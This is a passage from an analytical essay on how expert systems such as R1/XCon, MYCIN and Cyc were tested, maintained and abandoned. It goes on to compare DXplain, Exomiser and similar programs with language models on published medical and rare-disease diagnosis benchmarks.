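R1's rules suggest that the real task was somewhat like this. When McDermott ran the 20 sample orders, about a third of the rules applied to every order and another third applied to none. The unused rules were for unusual combinations of parts. A combination that occurs in one order in a hundred has a 60% chance of not appearing among 50 orders, in which case the test could not show whether R1 had the right rule for it. McDermott explained the disappointing results by saying that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders and was still "a very inexperienced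 configurer".

The 3% failure rate from the spring is harder to reconcile with the later reports. The experts may have been more lenient, since they were judging whether a configuration was acceptable, while plant staff could report anything they believed was wrong. A formal complaint procedure probably also increased the number of complaints.

Both the work and the program had also changed. By June the average order had become significantly more complex, and over the following months all of Digital's U.S. assembly plants began using R1. In October two Digital engineers extended it to a second computer, the VAX-11/750. Meanwhile, McDermott and three colleagues had rewritten R1 in a newer version of its programming language and removed redundant rules, leaving about 500 by June. For most of this period, then, the plants were probably not using the version that the experts had tested. The rewrite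 may have introduced new faults, but McDermott gives no figures for this.

The test therefore seems to have measured R1 reasonably well, and people at Digital expected too much from the corrections. Putting R1 to work was still sensible, because a person checked each configuration before anyone built the machine. McDermott worried that some of R1's supporters thought of it as an ordinary program that would eventually be finished. "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead", he wrote, and he thought of R1 as an expert that would always make some mistakes.

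### How the task grew

In July 1980 a manager at one of the plants complained that R1 added missing components to incomplete orders. This shocked McDermott, because Digital had wanted the program largely for that purpose. But when a plant received an incomplete order, which happened about 20% of the time, it built what it could and asked the customer what to do about the rest. The customer might want the leftover parts as spares. The technicians could not use a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered, even if it was technically perfect.

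The experts in the 1979 test could not have caught this problem, because they checked only whether the configurations were correct. To give the plant what it needed, McDermott and two colleagues changed R1 to configure each incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts added and once without the components that depended on them.

The plant then asked for another change because some customers ordered many nearly identical systems and wanted them arranged in a particular way, but R1 assumed typical use. Digital also wanted its sales offices to use R1, which meant the program had to fit a system into an actual room. Until then it had laid the cabinets out in a straight line, as if the room had no end, so it could not work out the length of some cables. These changes account for most of the rules that R1 gained between June and December 1980.

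| Reason for the new rules | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Configuring incomplete orders twice | 50 |
| Following a customer's special requirements | 100 |
| Fitting the system into a room | 100 |
| Filling gaps that the problem reports revealed | 100 |

About 250 of the 350 new rules thus let R1 do things that the tested version had not attempted, and only 100 corrected its performance on the original task. Adding the new rules was fairly easy. McDermott says the first two changes left the existing rules almost untouched, which he credits to the rule-based design.

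R1 slowed down as it grew. At the end of the test, it took about 2.5 minutes of computing time to process an average order. This rose to about five minutes after it began to run incomplete orders twice, and to about 15 when Digital moved it to a different computer. The company wanted less than two minutes, so one of the designers of R1's programming language had to write a faster version.

The range of products also kept growing. Stephen Polit of Digital says in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), edited from a talk the year before, that R1 had 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 the company made in the United States. According to KubeDojo, by November 1983 it had about 3,300 rules and descriptions of 5,500 components, 13 times as many as in 1979. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules.

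The limits that made the 1979 test manageable lasted less than a year, although R1 was still a narrow program by most standards, since it only configured Digital's computers. An equally good second test would have had to cover several types of computer, special requirements and room layouts, and the first test's results would have helped little with any of them.

### The cost of upkeep

McDermott estimates that R1 took less than one person-year of work before it could begin to replace human experts. Digital then set up a group to look after it, with 12 people in the first year. Apart from the manager, three collected data on components, five maintained and extended the program, and three worked on how the rest of the company used it. A full year's work by this group would be more than ten times the effort of building R1, though some of that work added new abilities rather than making repairs.

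The people who maintained the rules took about three months to become proficient in the programming language. Even with a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, the group needed about a year to take over the program, which by then had about 1,000 rules. Polit calls this a successful but difficult experience. He thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of any expert system, because a system that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete. Digital later created a 14-week course for such staff, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

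Digital had to do much of this work because it kept introducing new computers and components. By 1987, about half of R1's 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. A rule that was correct when an expert approved it could become wrong when Digital introduced a new cabinet, so a good test result could also go out of date. Whoever changed a rule had to understand how it interacted with the others, which became harder as the number of rules grew. McDermott had noticed as early as the 1980 rewrite that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to produce a convoluted set of rules, and he expected R1 to need rewriting more than once.

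### Later accuracy and savings

Digital considered the expense worthwhile. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page on R1, which Digital called XCon, the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95–98% and saved the company an estimated $25 million a year. According to a University of Auckland text, R1 cost many millions of dollars, and Digital put the savings at around $40 million a year. Its authors remember other manufacturers' installations waiting weeks for a cable that nobody had ordered, which suggests where such savings could come from.

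These figures seem to come from Digital, which had good reason to present R1 as a success. Any estimate of savings depends on how many mistakes people would have made without R1, and the two estimates differ by $15 million a year. The accuracy depends on what counts as an error, as the very different results from 1980 show. If 95–98% is right for all 80,000 orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 of them still came out wrong. That accuracy would still be a large improvement on 76%, and on a much broader task. Several years of corrections from daily use had given R1 far more knowledge than the 50 test orders could.

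R1 also influenced companies that had never used it. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, it was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other firms could judge the technology. They were judging it by a program that had an unusually suitable task and an owner willing to pay a permanent staff.

In 1987 R1 still performed satisfactorily, but Digital found it increasingly difficult to change. The company developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier and began to write R1's successor in it. Middlesex University describes the rewriting as expensive. By then R1 was one of a family of programs, including one that helped salespeople choose components and another that helped customers prepare a room for their new computer. In *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989), members of the company's team looked back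 on a decade of building these systems.

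## Where expert systems lasted and where they failed

Most companies that built an expert system in the early 1980s did not keep it running for as long as Digital kept R1. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced an important subset of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue by telephone and recorded how each had fared. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

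### Counting survivors

Gill found that the short-lived systems had generally met their technical and economic targets, and that the main reasons they did not last were managerial. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

These categories can hide technical problems. If users stop consulting a program because it gives foolish advice, a survey may record only that they did not accept it. A developer's departure also does more damage when nobody else can understand the program's rules. So Gill's result is good evidence that most of these programs did what their builders intended, but weaker evidence that technical problems played no part in their disappearance.

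The one-third figure probably makes expert systems look more successful than they were, because projects that collapsed early were unlikely to get into the catalogue. But companies also abandon ordinary software, and without a comparable figure for that, it is hard to say whether expert systems did unusually badly.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is much more positive. It collected published records of 440 expert systems in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later. Many of the systems had cut the time a task took from days to hours, minutes or seconds, and the review calls them "indispensable tools for effective management".

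The two pictures differ largely because of how the researchers found their cases. A company usually publishes an article about a system when it is new, and has little reason to publish another when it switches the system off. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, observe that published descriptions commonly cover prototypes or recently deployed systems, and so miss later problems. If the 440 systems had lasted only as well as Gill's, about 150 would still have been thriving after five years, but the literature would still describe 440 successes.

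Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found in *Expert systems in UK business* that the closer a project came to giving a company a competitive advantage, the less the company would reveal about it. Some of the best systems may therefore never have appeared in print. The 440 cases show how widely businesses used expert systems, but we can't calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many attempts there were.

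### Small systems for routine work

D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins were updating a 1984 report for the Alvey Directorate, which ran a British government research programme. They approached 15 organisations they expected to have interesting experience, including British Gas, Shell and Rolls-Royce, and left out the banks, which they thought were not ready to talk. The sample should therefore have favoured advanced work, although companies talked most freely about their simplest systems.

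Most of the working systems were still simple. The most experienced companies had 8 to 12 in operation, and a slightly larger group of companies had 2 to 5. A typical project took between three person-months and two person-years, excluding maintenance, and the average team had two or three members. Some well-known names in the field had not yet put any system into business use.

One of British Telecom's expert systems, for example, was for repairing the company's electronic office telephones. Apprentices repaired these under the supervision of experts, which took a lot of the experts' time. Two knowledge engineers interviewed one expert seven times. One of the engineers, a beginner, built the system and spent 14 weeks on it, while the expert spent less than ten days. The system had 270 rules and ran on a personal computer. British Telecom tested it at two repair centres and then used it at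 three. At one of these, an engineer who was not an expert could repair the circuit boards without asking for help.

Researchers had warned that it was very hard to get knowledge out of experts, but the British teams mostly disagreed, because they chose a different project if the expertise was hard to put into words. The success of small systems is therefore partly due to the builders' freedom to pick easy tasks, and it is weak evidence of how the same methods would have done on the work a company most needed to automate.

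Several years later, Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997) surveyed UK organisations in *The use of expert systems in business transformation* and found that the organisations made very little use of expert systems, and still often used the ones they had for routine work.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

A small system for a routine task mostly encounters the cases its builders had in mind. It may be brittle, meaning it fails sharply, often without warning, on cases just beyond those. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the best-known example. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, so replacing the fluid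 is urgent.

To explain the mistake, McCarthy noted that MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. Even patients were missing in one sense, because the program recorded facts about the current patient but could not compare one patient with another. Its builders could have added a special rule for cholera, but the program had no terms for stating the general principle that a cure is useless if the patient dies before it works.

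MYCIN did detect some inputs beyond its knowledge. If a physician entered a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, it displayed "unrecognized response" because the name was not on its list. The cholera bacterium was on the list, so the program continued the consultation and recommended a drug that was effective against it. No step checked whether the recommendation served the purpose of treating the patient. A certainty factor would not have helped either, because it measured confidence only in conclusions the program could draw, and the program could not conclude that a patient needed something other than an antibiotic.

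McCarthy saw a deeper cause in the rules themselves. People who know that two objects often make a noise when they collide can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain why they heard nothing, or predict that the dog will hear an intruder step on the gravel and bark. In a rule-based program, McCarthy writes, a rule "embodies a fact only as part of a specific procedure". MYCIN could use its knowledge of which drug kills which organism to choose a drug, but not to determine whether choosing a drug was the right thing to do.

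How much the example counts against MYCIN depends on who is using it. McCarthy thought the program did reasonably well if the user had common sense and understood its limits, and a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. He asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes for doctors' microcomputers. Some said yes, provided that someone kept its knowledge up to date. Others said it was nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it had no way to detect when a case was beyond its limits. The example also came from someone probing the program, so it doesn't show how often real patients would have exposed such a gap.

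Two years later, Bobrow and colleagues warned more generally that expert systems typically focus on one task and contain explicit knowledge, but often include no explicit account of that knowledge's limits. They called MYCIN "shallow" because its chains of reasoning were short and it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. They recommended that the knowledge engineer and the specialist work out, as part of the design, the conditions under which the knowledge stops applying.

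This is good advice but hard to follow, because a system's stated limits can be precise and still leave out the one that matters. A specialist can easily write down the range a patient's temperature should lie within. But if the rules also depend on the patient surviving for two weeks, the specialist takes this for granted and would think to write it down only after seeing a case where it was false.

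### Cyc

Bobrow and colleagues also called common-sense knowledge a "tar pit" and advised builders of expert systems to avoid tasks that depended on it. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought somebody would have to write this knowledge down. In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, he began Cyc, a knowledge base of the everyday facts that specialists take for granted. Expert systems could then use this general knowledge in unfamiliar cases, as people do. Lenat liked to illustrate the problem with a skin disease program that would diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty car, because it had rules about reddish spots but no rule that cars don't catch diseases.

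Cyc's staff wrote its knowledge by hand in a formal language based on logic. A statement can be true in one setting and false in another, so they divided the knowledge base into "microtheories", each of which only had to be internally consistent. One could include the statement that vampires do not exist, and another, about fiction, the statement that Dracula is a vampire. An early estimate was that the project would take about 350 person-years. It eventually took well over a thousand, and the number of statements grew into the tens of millions.

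Lenat's company, Cycorp, found some customers. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used Cyc to turn medical researchers' questions into searches of patient records. But Cyc was originally meant to be a shared foundation that would stop other expert systems from being brittle, and it did not become one.

People still disagree about what this proves. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it needed an endless supply of handwritten knowledge and could not develop on its own. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a 2023 paper that language models lack the explicit, traceable reasoning that Cyc provides and could learn from it. Traceable reasoning is valuable, but it is little use without the necessary facts. In 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation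 of what Cyc could and could not do.

Such an evaluation would be hard to design because nobody has a representative sample of common-sense questions, just as nobody has one of future chatbot requests. Lenat was trying to overcome the brittleness of narrow programs, but the system he built was much harder to test than they were.

### Why owners gave systems up

There is little evidence that brittleness, the most famous weakness of expert systems, ended many of them. Gill does not name it among the main causes of disuse. The clearest case is CabCon, one of eight expert systems that Nurminen and colleagues helped to develop at Nokia in the late 1980s. CabCon designed cables to a customer's requirements, but customers needed so many different cable structures that its rules could not produce enough variety. It also lacked a graphical interface, so engineers found it clumsy to correct its designs.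 Either fault alone might have been tolerable, but together they kept CabCon in limited, mostly experimental use until 1996.

Upkeep has better support as an explanation. Bobrow and colleagues describe projects that ended abruptly once the excitement of the prototype wore off and somebody worked out the cost of maintaining it. The developers of RFT, a system for designing radio circuits at Nokia, found it fairly easy to build a prototype using rules collected from experienced engineers, but had serious trouble keeping the rules up to date. Yet D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins thought the British systems were far less of a burden to maintain than large conventional business programs. The difference probably lies in size and pace of change. A few hundred rules about an existing telephone are much easier to maintain than R1's thousands of rules about products that changed every month.

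Small teams were vulnerable to losing staff. If two people understood a system and one left, half the knowledge of how it worked was lost. Projects also depended on a local manager, whom the 1984 report had called the "father" of the team. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins say that projects tended to decline once his support ended, and that his transfer to another job was the main reason some large developments failed.

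However, a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, which Nurminen and colleagues summarise, found no support for the idea that managers' backing or the difficulty of the problem affected success. Most of those systems were very small and had a single developer. The findings may not conflict, because someone who writes a small program for nearby colleagues may hardly need a manager's backing, while a team that spends two years on a large one does.

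Users sometimes refused systems that gave good answers. Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, used data on systems from the early and mid-1980s to test whether long-term use depended on how a system changed its users' work. Long-term use was significantly related to these changes, as research on job design predicts. People are more willing to keep using a system that gives them more control over a task or makes it less routine. Nokia's project-planning program fits this pattern. It could schedule tasks automatically to finish a project as early as possible, but most users moved the tasks by hand because this gave them more flexibility.

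The collapse of the market is easy to overrate as a cause. Gaines's *Knowledge Science and Technology* reproduces a 1985 forecast that sales of expert systems would rise from $74 million that year to $810 million in 1990, and sales of AI as a whole to $4.2 billion. Gill says that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. If Gill means the same forecast, expert systems made up less than a fifth of the predicted market. The largest item, at $1.57 billion, was special computers for AI programs.

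Dependence on expensive workstations hurt some systems. RFT was written in Lisp, the main AI programming language of the time, and needed such a workstation, which was one reason it never reached many users. But these workstations had made very little impact on British business, where most expert systems ran on ordinary personal computers. Businesses did not have to give up those systems when the market for special machines failed.

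The label "expert system" also disappeared faster than the technology. Gaines calls this the Michie effect, after the AI pioneer Donald Michie, who noted that people stop regarding a method as intelligent once they understand how it works. By 2000, most of the companies on a well-known list of expert-system tools no longer existed, and most of the survivors had moved into online commerce. But large companies were using "business rules", written in terms that managers could follow, inside ordinary database software. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had already met programmers who built specialists' knowledge into their products and saw no advantage in telling customers. A survey of expert-system use will miss programs that aren't called expert systems, which may partly explain the low usage that Coakes and colleagues reported.

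Overall, the evidence favours Gill's managerial explanation, though upkeep is partly a technical problem. The market's collapse better explains what happened to the tool makers than what happened to the systems already in use.

### The work that suited them

The developers of the Nokia systems could follow them for over a decade, so they could record survival in more detail than a survey can. The table shows what had happened to each system by about 2002.

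| System | Task | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants and other complex products | Still on sale from a separate company |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Graphical interface still in use with another program |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Moved to a separate company in 1992; possibly still in use |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Limited use until 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | In use until about 1997 |
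| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | In use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding information in equipment manuals | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Assessing applications for farm loans | Possibly still in use |

All eight tasks were highly repetitive, so each system kept paying for itself and its developers kept hearing about its faults. But Nurminen and colleagues chose these systems because they had lasted, and had no comparison group of short-lived systems, so repetition may have been just as common among the systems that failed.

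It is also doubtful whether the narrowest systems lasted best. Nurminen and colleagues count only DMG and MATIAS as narrow. These two produced finished answers for non-experts, while the other six mostly helped engineers with parts of a larger job. The Nokia team argues that a narrow system is more at risk when its field changes, because a new technology can move the whole problem outside the area it covers. A wider system usually still covers part of the problem, and its expert user can supply the rest. Two narrow systems are too few to confirm this. DMG went out of use in about 1992, while MATIAS, with a few thousand rules on Finnish loan regulations, may still have been in use ten years later.

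The engineers wanted to understand and adjust each design before accepting it, so an expert checked every answer as part of normal work. The users of MATIAS and DMG relied on the answers more or less blindly. A narrow system used this way can save more labour, but its owner needs much better evidence beforehand that its answers are right.

Bobrow and colleagues recommended tasks that take a specialist an hour or two and come up regularly. Simpler software can probably handle a task that takes a few minutes, and a much longer task tends to require more knowledge than a builder can collect. They turned down a request for a system to design device controllers (the circuits that connect equipment to a computer) because every controller had different requirements.

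CORPS, a system at British Gas, comes close to this description. It estimated how long the tubing in a new gas well would resist corrosion, assuming the worst case where information was missing. The company's corrosion expert needed about half a day to make this estimate by hand and a few minutes with the program. British Gas had him run CORPS instead of giving it to the teams that designed the wells, because he understood the limits of its model and could adjust the answer before passing it on.

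The drug company Eli Lilly went further with a system that monitored fermentation tanks. An employee named Phil, who had done this work, compared the system's conclusions with his own for a few weeks and was satisfied that they matched. The system then took over that part of his job, about 40 hours a month. Whenever it detected a problem or reached an uncertain conclusion about a tank, it paged Phil or an assistant. Phil retired in 1993, and his former colleagues were still writing about "Phil in a box" in 2000. In both cases the owner arranged for a person to handle what the program could not, which made its brittleness much less dangerous.

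### Failures that a test could have caught

Eli Lilly's few weeks of comparison were a sensible test because the cases came from real work and a specialist judged each one. Many companies probably did less. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins could not establish how British teams usually checked that a system was fit for its purpose, and presumed it was often a matter of opinion. Independent audits before general release were unusual.

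Bobrow and colleagues suggested collecting five to ten test cases at the start of a project, which builders would use to draw out the specialist's knowledge and later to test the program. This is a reasonable way to build a system, but it gives a poor measure of how well the system performs, because handling old cases without error had proved little about MYCIN or R1, and even ten new cases would be too few.

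A small test could have caught the cholera mistake. MYCIN's list had only 120 organisms, so a tester could have entered each one in a simple case and read the advice. But the judges would have had to ask whether the patient would live, because they would have approved the tetracycline if they had checked only whether it killed the organism.

Nokia could have found CabCon's main weakness by running it on a random sample of past customer enquiries and counting the ones it could not handle. Xerox did something similar with Pride, a program that helped engineers design the paper path in copying machines. In one test, Pride found flaws in an engineer's design, helped locate their source and proposed an alternative without them. A trial with a full-sized database would also have shown that some DXCON operations took about half an hour, a problem its developers never fully solved.

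Schlumberger, an oil-services company, had an expert system called the Dipmeter Advisor that interpreted measurements of the tilt of rock layers in boreholes. The team learned only late in development that the expert behind its rules worked very differently from a number of others. Using several specialists as judges would have helped, because a test marked by that expert alone would not have revealed the difference, however many cases it contained.

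A trial in the workplace can predict whether people will use a system, which no accuracy test can do. The trial has to include people with no stake in the project, not just the "friendly users" that Bobrow and colleagues recommended starting with. Before release, the owner could also partly test upkeep by asking the people who will maintain the system to add a new product or regulation without the builders' help, then checking how long they take and whether the system still gets the old cases right.

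Other expert systems failed for reasons that testing the program could not have revealed. DXCON configured several hundred telephone exchanges and went out of use when that part of Nokia's business shrank. At Xerox, a team spent three months on a prototype called Darn, which helped technicians repair a computer disk unit so unreliable that it took up 30–50% of the repair group's resources. The project then paused for three months. When the team returned, the old disk had been replaced by a new one, which had a single circuit board that technicians could simply swap.

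## Direct comparisons of expert systems and language models

DXplain, a diagnosis program that Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s, is still in use, so researchers can give it and a language model the same patient cases and score both against the same gold standard. DXplain was one of the four programs that Berner and colleagues compared in 1994, and its knowledge base now covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 clinical findings.

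### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared DXplain with the early-2024 versions of two general models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. They used 36 difficult cases from three academic medical centres, the same cases that Friedman and colleagues had given to physicians in the 1990s. Definitive tests, follow-up or an autopsy had established each diagnosis. The researchers found no sign that anyone had published the cases, so the language models had probably not seen them in training.

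Each system had to rank 25 possible diagnoses. The language models received the text of the case. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so three physicians marked the findings in each case. Two of the researchers then translated every finding that at least two physicians had marked into DXplain's terms. Neither the physicians nor these two researchers knew the diagnoses. A list of acceptable synonyms from the cases' original authors determined what counted as a match.

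| System and input | Correct diagnosis in top 25, with laboratory results | In top five | In top 25, without laboratory results | In top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 26 (72%) | 14 | 20 (56%) | 10 |
| DXplain, relevant findings only | 23 (64%) | 14 | 18 (50%) | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 23 (64%) | 13 | 15 (42%) | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 21 (58%) | 8 | 14 (39%) | 10 |

With all findings and laboratory results, DXplain led GPT-4 by three cases (P = .36) and Gemini by five (P = .19). Without laboratory results, it led GPT-4 by five (P = .09) and Gemini by six (P = .08). None of these differences was statistically significant. The P value is the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good systems.

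The evidence that DXplain outperformed GPT-4 is weak. DXplain solved 27 cases and GPT-4 solved 24, if a case counts as solved when the system listed the diagnosis for any version of it. DXplain solved seven that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 solved four that DXplain missed. Two equally good systems would split 11 such cases at least this unevenly more than half the time. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from DXplain trailing by 10 percentage points to leading by 26. A test would need about 340 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as large as the one observed.

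DXplain's lead over GPT-4 also depended on which findings the physicians entered. When they entered only those they thought relevant, DXplain solved 23 cases with laboratory results, the same number as GPT-4. Feldman and colleagues say that they entered all the findings to imitate a future version of the program connected to hospital records, and that people currently enter only the findings they consider relevant.

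Two other features of the test favoured DXplain. Its knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses, just as INTERNIST-I's had contained every diagnosis in its own test. The researchers work in the laboratory that built DXplain, and the two who translated the findings knew its vocabulary well. They took precautions, such as recruiting physicians from outside the DXplain team to mark the findings, but an independent group might have entered the cases less skilfully.

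Small changes in method can matter more than the choice of system. Feldman and colleagues cite an evaluation by Rutledge, who gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases and found the correct diagnosis among its first six suggestions in about 22 of them (61%). When Feldman and colleagues asked GPT-4 for at least 25 diagnoses, it listed the correct one among its first five in only 13 cases. One extra place on the list is unlikely to explain the difference of nine cases. Asking for at least 25 diagnoses may have changed the order in which GPT-4 listed them, or the two evaluations may have applied different standards for a match.

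All three systems produced 25 disease names, and the same list of synonyms worked for each, so the test doesn't show that an expert system's answers are easier to score. DXplain's errors were easier to examine, though, because its developers could often trace a missed diagnosis to an entry in the knowledge base. In a case of aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), the program counted the patient's three-week history of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. In another case, the profile of the correct disease lacked one of the patient's laboratory findings. DXplain's developers can correct both entries, but GPT-4 has no comparable entry to correct when it misses a diagnosis.

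### Twenty-one models and lists of possible diagnoses

Both language models in that test are now several generations old. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but no expert system. Each model worked through 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, it first had to select the diseases worth considering (the differential diagnosis), then choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment.

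Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the researchers' own hospital group, reports that every model named the final diagnosis correctly more than 90% of the time but failed on the list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The paper reports only that failure rates on the lists "often" exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early, when a physician would keep several possibilities open.

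However, the scoring rule could produce much of this gap. An answer received full credit only if it included every disease in the manual's answer key and no wrong ones, and anything less counted as a failure. Suppose a question involves ten candidate diseases, and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole list right with probability

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

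This model is right about 85% of the diseases but would fail on 80% of the lists. If it were equally reliable on a final diagnosis, which requires only one judgement, it would fail 15% of the time.

The paper's other results suggest that the real difference is smaller but not zero. The models' average accuracy across all kinds of question was between 81% and 90%. In the paper's regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on lists than on final diagnoses. That gap is much smaller than the gap in failure rates, probably because the accuracy figure gives credit for partly correct answers.

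Part of the remaining difference arises because a model has to draw up the list before it sees most of the test results. *RareLens* (2026) measured this effect with the same scoring rule at both stages. Its diagnostic system, which is built on language models, had the correct disease in its top five in 79.6% of cases at the first visit and 96.1% once the results had arrived. This gap of 16.5 percentage points arose without any all-or-nothing scoring, but it comes from different cases and a specialised system, so it is only a rough guide to the 21 general models.

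Other evidence points to a real weakness in reasoning. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) tested language models and physicians on prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% on matching questions, but on questions that described a patient, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician. Both kinds of question came from the same narrow field, so limiting the subject did not make the models equally good at everything within it.

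Rao and colleagues also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and web search, which probably lowered the scores. The cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would have raised the scores. One medical student scored each answer. No physicians took the test, so the results can't show whether doctors would have met the same all-or-nothing standard. Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians.

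Its new summary score, PrIME-LLM, also needs care. The researchers plotted a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon and divided its area by the area of a perfect one. For accuracies a, b, c, d and e in order around the pentagon, this gives

(ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

If all five are equal, the score is the accuracy squared, so 90% becomes 81% and 80% becomes 64%. The models scored between 64% and 78%. Rao and colleagues say the measure separates the models better than accuracy does, but squaring alone would spread them out in this way, and the two measures ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.98).

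### Rare diseases: larger tests

The largest direct comparisons concern rare genetic diseases, for which specialists have spent years building structured knowledge bases. Exomiser, a widely used program that draws on such knowledge bases, compares a patient's abnormalities with the recorded features of each disease. The abnormalities are coded in a standard vocabulary, the Human Phenotype Ontology. Exomiser can also use genetic data.

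Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, ran Exomiser and seven language models on 5,213 published cases without genetic data. Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. The gap was wider for the top ten, where Exomiser included the correct disease in 58.5% of cases and o1-preview in 36.8%. With this many cases, chance cannot explain the difference.

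The study's design may explain part of the result. Reese and colleagues started from coded terms, which are Exomiser's natural input, and used a program to turn them into a plain description for the language models, so the models were never given a doctor's own account of the patient. The researchers also belong to the group that developed Exomiser.

They scored the answers automatically because two human scorers in an earlier study of published hospital cases had agreed on only 66% of their scores. Exomiser's answers already had disease codes, but a program had to match the language models' answers to codes, and it failed for 6% of them. If the same share of first-ranked answers went unmatched, and all the unmatched ones were correct, Exomiser's lead would fall from 12 points to 6, so unmatched names probably can't account for the whole gap.

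Four months later, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result on the same collection of cases. RaDaR, the model it describes, is a fairly small language model further trained on about 154,000 real and synthetic rare disease cases. It had the correct disease in its top five 48.2% of the time, ahead of Exomiser and the other older tools by the paper's scoring. But Reese and colleagues had found the correct disease in Exomiser's top three 46.3% of the time and in its top ten 58.5%. Exomiser's top-five figure by their scoring must lie between those two and could easily exceed 48.2%, so which system ranks higher may depend on who scores them.

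Which system does best also depends on the measure. On a second collection of coded cases, gpt-oss, a general model from OpenAI, had the correct disease in its top five most often (55.0%), just ahead of RaDaR (53.9%). But LIRICAL, an older program that calculates how strongly each finding supports each disease, ranked the correct disease first most often.

RaDaR's advantage was clearest when it could read hospital records directly. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, its top five diagnoses included the correct disease for 66.9% of patients when it read the full text, but for only 35.1% when it received the same records as coded terms. Its accuracy fell similarly at two other hospitals. RaDaR learned from full text, so this comparison overstates how much a system designed around codes would lose. Still, Chen and colleagues found that coding had introduced mistakes and removed important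 details. Restricting a program's vocabulary makes its input easy to inspect, but can exclude facts needed for the diagnosis.

Systems that combine a language model with specialised tools have outperformed Exomiser in tests that include genetic data. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, in which a language model directs more than 40 tools and sources and checks its hypotheses against them. On 168 patients with genetic data, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 69.1% of cases, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. On 163 other cases without genetic data, it ranked the correct disease first in 64.4%, compared with an average of 54.6% for five experienced physicians who saw the same coded findings. *RareCollab* (2026) reports that another framework of this kind found the correct answer 20 to 27 percentage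 points more often than Exomiser.

A weakness of all these studies is that the developers of the leading system ran the test. The teams behind DXplain, Exomiser, RaDaR, DeepRare and RareCollab each found their own system ahead. When Chen and colleagues ran DeepRare on the Peking patients, it scored almost 35 points below RaDaR, although they could not reproduce two of DeepRare's components. This does not imply dishonesty. Developers know how to get the best from their own system and tend to choose the kind of case it was built for.

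On the published evidence, language models and hybrids built on them now have the advantage in rare diseases when they can read full records or use specialised tools. When cases are already coded, the best older programs remain competitive. For general hospital cases, it is unclear which type of system does better, because DXplain's small lead was over models from 2024, and Rao and colleagues found that newer models generally did better than older ones.

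### How hard the answers were to score

The outputs of expert systems and language models were both fairly easy to score. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier check in which clinicians decided whether a model's answer matched the patient's known disease. The clinicians agreed with each other at 0.89 on a chance-corrected scale, compared with only about 0.18 for MYCIN's eight judges. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, agreed with the clinicians at 0.95 to 0.97 on first-ranked answers and 0.83 to 0.87 on lists of five.

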